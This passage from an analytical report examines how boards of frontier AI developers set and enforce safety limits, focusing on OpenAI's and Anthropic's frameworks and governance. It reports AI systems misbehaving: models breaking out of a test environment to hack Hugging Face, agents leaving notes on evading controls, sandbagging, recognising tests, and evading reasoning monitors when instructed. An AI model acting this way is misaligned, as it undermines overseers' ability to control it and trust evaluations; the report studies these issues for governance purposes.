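The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommends what to do, but the same executive appoints its members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so managers can rewrite the limits unless directors step in. The Financial Stability Board would expect directors to approve any changes first.

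The 2025 version also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. These attempts are a reasonable way to test a safeguard, but they don't show how quickly a warning reaches someone who can stop a release.

OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and promised to revise the framework. The revision was already under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

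OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 and released the model two days later. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns for strong nonprofit control of OpenAI, pointed out that month that the framework had not changed since April 2025. The framework therefore still had no standard for Critical safeguards, and the group argues that OpenAI improvised them. Even if the safeguards were good, OpenAI had to set the standard for them while judging whether they met it.

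In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, and adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. Its top level for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development. Instead, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it doesn't quantify.

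Not For Private Gain calls this document "a watered-down version" of the older one, though the newer document is broader in one respect, because it sets a lower bar for what counts as a disaster. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Managers present material changes in the newer document to the SSC, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, "for oversight". That phrase is uncomfortably close to the wording used for boards that merely "receive" or "note" a risk appetite statement.

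### When rivals ignore their own limits

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

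These conditions are better than an unwritten exception, which managers could invoke whenever a launch was urgent. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and small increases in risk can add up across companies. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 1% yearly risk of disaster, and five other companies each relax their own limits enough to add 0.1 percentage points. Each of the five can argue that its contribution is minor, although together they have raised the risk by half, to 1.5%.

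Anthropic has changed its position on when to pause or delay development more than once. Its policy used to include a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise but included a narrower one to delay development if Anthropic led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

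Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that assess both the overall risk from AI and the marginal risk, the part that its own models add. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company can signal in a report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead. If the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that elects most of the directors, must both approve. Anthropic's directors therefore have a firmer role than OpenAI's do under the Preparedness Framework, because managers need their agreement when a rival's behaviour becomes the argument for release.

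In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic can still change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. Requiring good reasons for a decision can improve it, but a board that wants a limit also has to name a result it will not accept, whatever the reasons given.

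Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did. Internal councils of managers reviewed its plans when a model neared a threshold. That same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk, and left release decisions to a leadership team. The word "uniquely" has much the same effect as OpenAI's exception, since the promise doesn't cover a model that gives no more help than a competitor's.

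xAI chose numbers. In August 2025 it set two conditions for deploying a model: the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and it must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. Directors could check both figures easily. But xAI didn't connect either one with a level of harm, and a 50% ceiling on lying would be hard to defend to anybody who had to rely on the model's answers.

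### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also worked out what a company would score if, on every criterion, it copied whichever of the twelve did best.

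| Area | Median | Copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without any scientific advance. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks have had both for years. A board without either has to rely on the people who build the models to report their own breaches.

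Analysing risk is harder, and even the best practices combined score only 39% on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many also wrote that they "may consider" a pause, which does not commit them to pausing, and several weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

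The percentages are rougher than they look. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, and the standard they used came from SaferAI's own proposals. A company also earns points for having a commitment even if the commitment is poor or the company doesn't keep it, so a framework with one strict, enforceable limit could score below one with dozens of vague promises. The finding about risk tolerances depends much less on the scoring method, since a reader can confirm it by looking for a probability in the documents.

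### From a tolerance to something measurable

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, set out how a company could fill that gap. The company first sets a risk tolerance, such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that someone uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then break the path to that harm into steps and estimate the probability of each. The company uses the tolerance and these estimates to derive two thresholds, one for a risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for a control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, or development stops until they do.

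Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model for such an attack, and each has a 0.5% chance of success with the model's full help (the numbers are invented). The chance of a successful attack is then roughly 10% a year. If the board will tolerate only 1%, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of the groups. If the next model raises each group's chance to 5%, the safeguards must stop at least 99%. A board that sets any two of the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards therefore also determines the third.

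Campos and colleagues suggest choosing the tasks by surveying experts repeatedly until their answers settle. Experts might say, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by ten percentage points. Directors could interpret a score on that task, which they usually can't do with a score on an ordinary benchmark.

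OpenAI requires its staff to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, which is close to a control indicator. It reported in *Path to Astra* that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it didn't give the refusal rate it had required, or the risk that would remain at 91.5%. A rate per request also doesn't show the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has further safeguards, including software that monitors conversations and can block them, so the real figure should be lower. A board would need to know how likely an attacker is to get past all the safeguards combined.

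The method's weak point is the number of groups. If 200 groups try each year instead of 20, safeguards that stop 90% of them leave a yearly risk of about 10%, ten times the tolerance, yet every measured indicator stays the same.

### Three thousand quiet years

A company would need a very long record without a disaster to avoid much of this guesswork. If the yearly probability of a disaster is *p*, the chance of going *n* years without one is about *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* reaches 3. So *n* years without a disaster rule out only yearly probabilities above about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 such years. Six developers with equally dangerous models could pool their records and do it in about 500 years, but only if none of them changed their models during that time.

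Other industries gather experience faster because they run many similar machines at once. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Even so, proving from a clean record that a plane meets the target would take three billion flight hours, or two centuries for a fleet of 5,000 planes that each flew 3,000 hours a year.

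Aviation regulators based their figure on accident statistics. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the plane's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures in every ten million flight hours. They then assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an arbitrary number, and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

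To meet the target, manufacturers measure how often parts fail and calculate how often the failures will coincide. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation depends on the two failures being independent. Boeing's MCAS software relied on a single sensor, with only the pilots as a backup.

Nuclear regulators justify their risk targets by comparing them with other dangers people live with. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The US regulator aims for a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident.

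Nuclear plant operators also multiply the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate the risk of an accident. The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had at least five major core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the one in 10,000 that international advisers wanted for existing plants. Operators have learned that these estimates can go wrong when one event causes several failures, as at Fukushima, where a single wave disabled power supplies that were supposed to back each other up.

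AI developers can copy aviation's method of multiplying failure rates, but they don't yet have the evidence to justify it. They can measure how often a model fails to refuse a harmful request and how often a monitor misses one that gets through. They can't safely multiply the two rates, because a trick that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. Unlike the weather and birds that endanger aircraft, attackers deliberately look for such tricks.

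### What stands in for experience

Without a long record, a board has to rely on substitutes, and capability tests are the most concrete. They measure what a model can do under test conditions. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on ability because users keep finding better ways to use a model after release. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A board could sensibly insist on this rule, since it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model.

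Expert estimates fill in the remaining steps between a model's abilities and harm. Suppose a board sets a limit of one in 1,000 (0.1%) a year, and five experts put the risk at 1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The ordinary average is 0.24%, so the model fails. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is 0.04%, so the model passes. A manager who is allowed to choose the method after seeing the estimates controls the result, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did with their assumption about deposits. The board should therefore choose the method before the experts give their estimates.

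A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer may argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that the model wouldn't try to cause harm. Directors can use a safety case to see the argument's assumptions and ask someone independent to challenge the weakest one, but the format can't make up for missing evidence.

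Counts of incidents and near misses come closest to real experience. If a developer's agents break out of their test environments 20 times a year, and one escape in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.2%. The company can count the escapes, but the one in 10,000 is another guess. The count may also be too low. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI discovered that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had made it public, about a week later.

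### When a model recognises the test

All of these substitutes except the incident counts depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to appear below a capability threshold, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might behave unusually well when its conduct is being tested.

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. OpenAI put Astra through tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If Astra had a clean record over 300 independent tests (an invented number), the rule of 3/*n* would let us rule out an attack rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But if Astra recognised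 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are informative, and the bound rises to about 10%. We wouldn't know which tests it had recognised, or that it had recognised any.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. It was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the monitors read. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but gives little reason to think that it does so without instruction, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A board still has to know about this, because a clean test result is weaker evidence if the model could have produced it whether or not it had the ability being tested.

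Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI responds to sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing, by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming the highest ability the model might be hiding. That assumption protects the public only if testers have some idea how much the model is hiding. If they have none, the cautious course is to treat the model as over the threshold.

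### Why a capability threshold may be enough for a board

Despite these faults, a board can have good reasons to make a capability threshold its main limit. The best one is that a low enough threshold makes the unknown numbers irrelevant. If a model gives would-be poisoners no more help than a library does, it adds almost nothing to the danger, whether there are 20 such people or 20,000. To enforce that limit, directors need convincing evidence that the model gives no more help than that, which they can get before anyone is hurt and without estimating the yearly chance of mass death.

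A limit on a model's abilities also suits the people who have to enforce it. A part-time director can understand whether amateurs completed a laboratory task with the model's help, and an outside tester can repeat the trial, but few directors could tell whether a risk estimate of 0.04% should have been 0.24%. TEPCO's executives asked for years of further study because they were disputing a forecast, whereas an AI developer's managers would have to dispute something witnesses have already seen the model do.

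OpenAI's Astra model is some evidence that this can work. In testing, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, without having to predict how many criminals would use it. OpenAI had already kept its largest training run on hold, partly because of early signs that Astra might reach that level.

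But the argument works only while models stay below the capability threshold. Once a model has crossed it, the board must decide when development may resume and whether the safeguards are strong enough for release. Those decisions depend on how many people will attack the safeguards and how often the safeguards will fail, neither of which the threshold measures. A board that relies on a capability threshold should therefore set the conditions for restarting at the same time as the conditions for stopping. It could set the share of attacks that the safeguards must withstand, have outside testers measure it, and require its own vote before work resumes. If it waits until a model has crossed the threshold, it will be choosing the standard while a finished product is on hold and managers are pressing to launch it.

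## How AI company boards have acted in practice

To block a finished model, directors need to know the facts about it and make their refusal hold. AI company boards have seldom shown in public that they can do both. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. An OpenAI safety committee has since formally asked the company to delay two models. But in 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs of a serious incident about two months before the company understood it, and outsiders don't know when the committee learned of it. For Anthropic and the other developers, the public record mostly shows who holds the votes, with very little about how directors have used them.

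### OpenAI, 2023: a dismissal that lasted four days

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Four of the six directors made the decision. The nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duties to a charitable mission, so no investor had a vote.

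Helen Toner, one of the four, explained the charge in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey described one such case in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman told directors that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but the documents Toner requested showed approval for only one.

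Some of these complaints are more serious than others. ChatGPT ran on a model similar to ones OpenAI already offered, and managers saw the launch as a modest experiment, so they may honestly have considered it too minor to report. A false statement about a safety approval is much worse, because directors can't enforce a limit if they wrongly believe someone has checked that it was met. It is also worse than anything in Adams and Ferreira's model, where the chief executive withholds information but doesn't lie.

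Besides the directors' account, there is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's next board hired. In March 2024 the firm attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

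There was therefore little doubt that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but over a weekend they lost the practical ability to enforce their decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and offered to hire them all. The dismissal also put at risk a deal in which many employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted for it left the board.

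The directors could dismiss a chief executive but had no power to make staff work for his successor. They also never explained to staff what Altman had done, and they had no written rule to cite. Dismissing him for a documented breach of a limit known throughout the company would have been easier to defend, though perhaps not to employees who were about to lose a share sale.

Dismissing the chief executive is also a poor way to enforce limits because it costs the company so much. Suppose dismissal would destroy half of a company's value, while delaying a model for a month would cost 1%. A chief executive who withholds one test result has little reason to fear dismissal, since everybody knows the directors won't give up half the company's value over a single report. They could afford to delay a model every time a result was withheld.

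### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's safety committee got that kind of power in writing in October 2025. The company was turning its business into a public benefit corporation and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

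The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) part of the nonprofit's board and gives it an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the chair also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they get.

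The committee can overrule the thresholds, so managers can't argue that a model must be released because it passed. This power is valuable when managers wrote the thresholds. The committee has strong enforcement powers, but no test result obliges it to halt anything, and it has published no limit or risk appetite of its own.

The agreement also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The mission is broader than safety. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. A director may therefore count a model's benefits to humanity as a reason to release it.

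Suppose launching a medical model six months early would save 5,000 lives but carries some chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10,000 lives and the directors should wait. If it is 0.01%, the expected loss is 1,000 and they should launch. The mission rule removes profit from this calculation but doesn't help directors judge the probability of disaster. They would probably get both that probability and the estimate of 5,000 lives saved from managers.

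Money may still influence the directors. They must ignore the share price when they judge a model's safety, but they also oversee a charity whose spending depends on the value of its shares. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also has the right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this right rewards speed, which is a reasonable concern.

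### Two formal delays

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. In May 2026 he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had delayed models by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back.

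Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee at a frontier developer has slowed anything down. The initiative came from directors, whereas at Boeing after 2021, managers set the later production dates and the directors supported them.

But the testimony lacks most of the details we would need to judge the delays: which models and dangers were involved, how long the company waited, and whether it changed anything in the meantime. A two-day wait for missing paperwork and a two-month wait for a better safeguard would both count as a formal delay. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit supervised the business.

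The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays barely affected them. The requests for more data may matter more than the two formal delays, since the committee doesn't have to refuse anything if it can wait for an answer. But the requests could equally mean that managers kept bringing incomplete files to the final review. A delay that made OpenAI miss a launch date it had promised to customers would better test whether managers accept the committee's authority.

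### The Hugging Face incident and the people who saw it coming

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline of what staff knew, drawing mostly on OpenAI's reports and on news coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| From May 12 | AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages. A team noticed in May but didn't understand what it meant. |
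| June 27 | Staff who respond to incidents linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server. |
| July 7 | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible. |
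| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role. |

About nine weeks passed between the first messages and Hugging Face's announcement. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman about further warning signs reported in the press. One agent had left notes on how later agents could free themselves from OpenAI's controls. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced.

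Very little is public about what the directors knew. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, so the committee was informed at some point afterwards. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the messages in May, the advice in June or the server crash in July. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of earlier incidents and of any concerns people raised about its testing, so a court may eventually find out what the directors knew.

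The June 27 advice is the most troubling entry because the people who gave it had connected the activity with the test, and the test still continued. As at TEPCO, the activity could go on without anyone declaring the danger acceptable. But the advice looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time. If staff see hundreds of odd events a month and nearly all are harmless, most advice to carry on will be right, and a committee of part-time directors can't read about every event.

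The committee could instead list a few types of event that staff must always report to it, such as any sign that a model has found a way around its isolation. If staff had been required to report within 48 hours, Kolter would have heard by June 29, eight days before OpenAI resumed testing. The committee might still have let the test continue, since the staff who knew most about it saw no need to stop, but directors could have asked them why.

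Measurement failed too. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. Even perfect reporting to the board doesn't help if no person or program has produced a warning.

The incident also raises the question of whether the committee can stop a dangerous test. The agreement expressly lets it halt a release, but these models did their damage before OpenAI released them, so a power limited to releases would not have protected Hugging Face. The committee also oversees development, and its approval right might cover such a test. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the right. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish it.

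### Part-time directors, most of them on both boards

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to supporting the Safety and Security Committee, and noted that the nonprofit had no chief executive. The coalition behind it wants stronger nonprofit control, so it has a reason to stress such gaps, and OpenAI may have such staff without having announced them. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

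The committee needs staff. If it had five members and each spent as many hours on safety as an average director spends on all board work (242 a year), they would work about 1,200 hours in total, less than one full-time employee does. Under the 2025 agreement, the company must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The directors could therefore insist on staff, but they would do better to hire their own, because people on loan from the company would go back to the managers they had been checking.

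Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. Any majority of six must therefore include at least four people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on keeping the two roles separate. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker she thought it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

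Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it. That protects a cautious director quite well, unless the nonprofit's board also wants that director removed.

The second exception is Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee. He joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026, after the coalition complained that OpenAI still had only one director outside the company's board. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

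In a personal statement on joining the OpenAI board, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of permanently losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano's subjective estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two weeks later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

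Taken literally, the two statements together would require OpenAI to stop. A 4% annual risk is 400 times the one-in-10,000 target for severe damage to existing nuclear reactors. But Christiano was estimating the risk from the whole industry, much of which would remain if OpenAI stopped alone, and Altman's speech was not a board decision. Neither gave a figure for "acceptable" risk. Since the committee now has a member willing to estimate the risk numerically, it could reasonably be expected to set a numerical limit.

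OpenAI has also begun to let outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Such assessors could be the independent channel that theorists recommend, provided that their findings go directly to the committee and not through the managers whose work they assess.

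The public has seen less progress. The 2025 agreement requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. There was no sign of it by early December.

### Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a small safety committee

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes two centres of power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven founders. The trust elects a majority of directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

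Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that Anthropic's public shareholders generally can't change the outcome of any vote. If most of the seven founders can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, it is split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

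This structure makes it easier for directors to enforce a safety limit, because investors who are angry about a delayed model can sell their shares but can't replace the directors who delayed it. However, investors couldn't replace OpenAI's directors in 2023 either, and the pressure that defeated those directors came mostly from staff.

The trust also has less control over the board than its majority suggests. It elects four of seven directors, but one of those seats has additional approval requirements (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*), so the trust can fill only three entirely as it likes. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), leaving a board of six on which the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. If the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the other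 three had disagreed, the chief executive's vote would have let it go ahead.

By late October, the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. None of them is a machine-learning specialist. That expertise matters less for choosing directors than for judging a model's test results, but the trustees sometimes have to do both, because Anthropic needs their approval when it justifies a release mainly by the risks that competitors already create.

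Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the company's leaders and staff have the final word, the same two groups that prevailed at OpenAI in 2023. Employees might use this power to protect the company's mission, but they might also use it when a long delay threatens the value of their shares.

Outside investors would find it hard to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma explains that a shareholder or group can sue only after holding at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. The pool excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites a Reuters figure of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's expected value. If the pool makes up two-thirds of that value, a 10% stake in the pool would cost $100 billion.

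#### Who decides about a release

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its documents, the committee's members were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan has plenty of experience with products that need proof of safety before sale, but he also has Novartis to run. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, stock exchange rules let Anthropic put an executive on the committee that nominates directors. It chose its president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister.

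The committee helps oversee model safety, but managers make the decisions. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, judge whether the risk assessments and release plans are adequate. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit mandate that the company defer to its board about releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's directors could still order a halt, because a corporation's board has general authority over its business. But they would have to step in on their own initiative, while OpenAI's committee has a written right of approval.

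Anthropic's directors also have more freedom in what they weigh. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this gives them "legal latitude" to consider outsiders when deciding whether to deploy a system. The directors may use that latitude to be cautious, but they are not required to. They also decide how to weigh the interests, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* observes of public benefit corporations in general.

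Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). There is no public record of Anthropic's directors facing such a test.

### What a pause would cost

Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should have the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. If the delay would cause a crisis, the board's power to order one is mostly theoretical.

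We can do a rough version for Anthropic with Mowshowitz's figures. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and it had $131 billion on hand. During a delay it would still sell its existing models, so suppose it loses only its growth. Another 45% rise would have added about $7.6 billion in quarterly revenue. Losing that would cost it less than 6% of its cash, so it could afford to wait.

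A long halt would be much harder. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Assuming the payments are spread evenly over ten years, that is $80 billion a year, more than the $67 billion the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing. When directors approve such contracts, they also decide how long the company could afford to stop, years before anyone knows what the models will be able to do. A board that took its risk appetite seriously would treat the contracts as part of it.

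Anthropic doesn't intend to slow the whole field by itself. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing the company to host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to its other proposals for slowing AI development only if the industry acts together. This position fits the scaling policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 and is an honest answer to the problem of less careful competitors, but it makes Anthropic's limit depend partly on companies its directors don't control.

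### Founders who can replace the board

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, one or two people can choose the directors, so they could replace any who refused a release. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half at Alphabet. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. According to regulatory filings from before that deal, Elon Musk held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders can fill only a minority of the board seats unless they change the rules.

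Founder control can also limit risk. Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a profitable model without investors outvoting them, which the head of an ordinary company can't count on. But that limit would depend on the founder's judgement at the time, and a risk appetite is supposed to bind the founder too.

The formal duties of these boards' committees add little oversight of AI. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed that Alphabet add AI oversight to the charter of its audit and compliance committee. Alphabet's directors opposed the proposal, and it failed in a vote that the founders could decide by themselves. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, has a committee for audit and risk and another for privacy, which a regulator required. OpenAI has given a board committee an explicit right to halt a model, but none of the three companies is known to have done the same.

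### Models that the companies keep to themselves

A right to halt releases may also be becoming less effective. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

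"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

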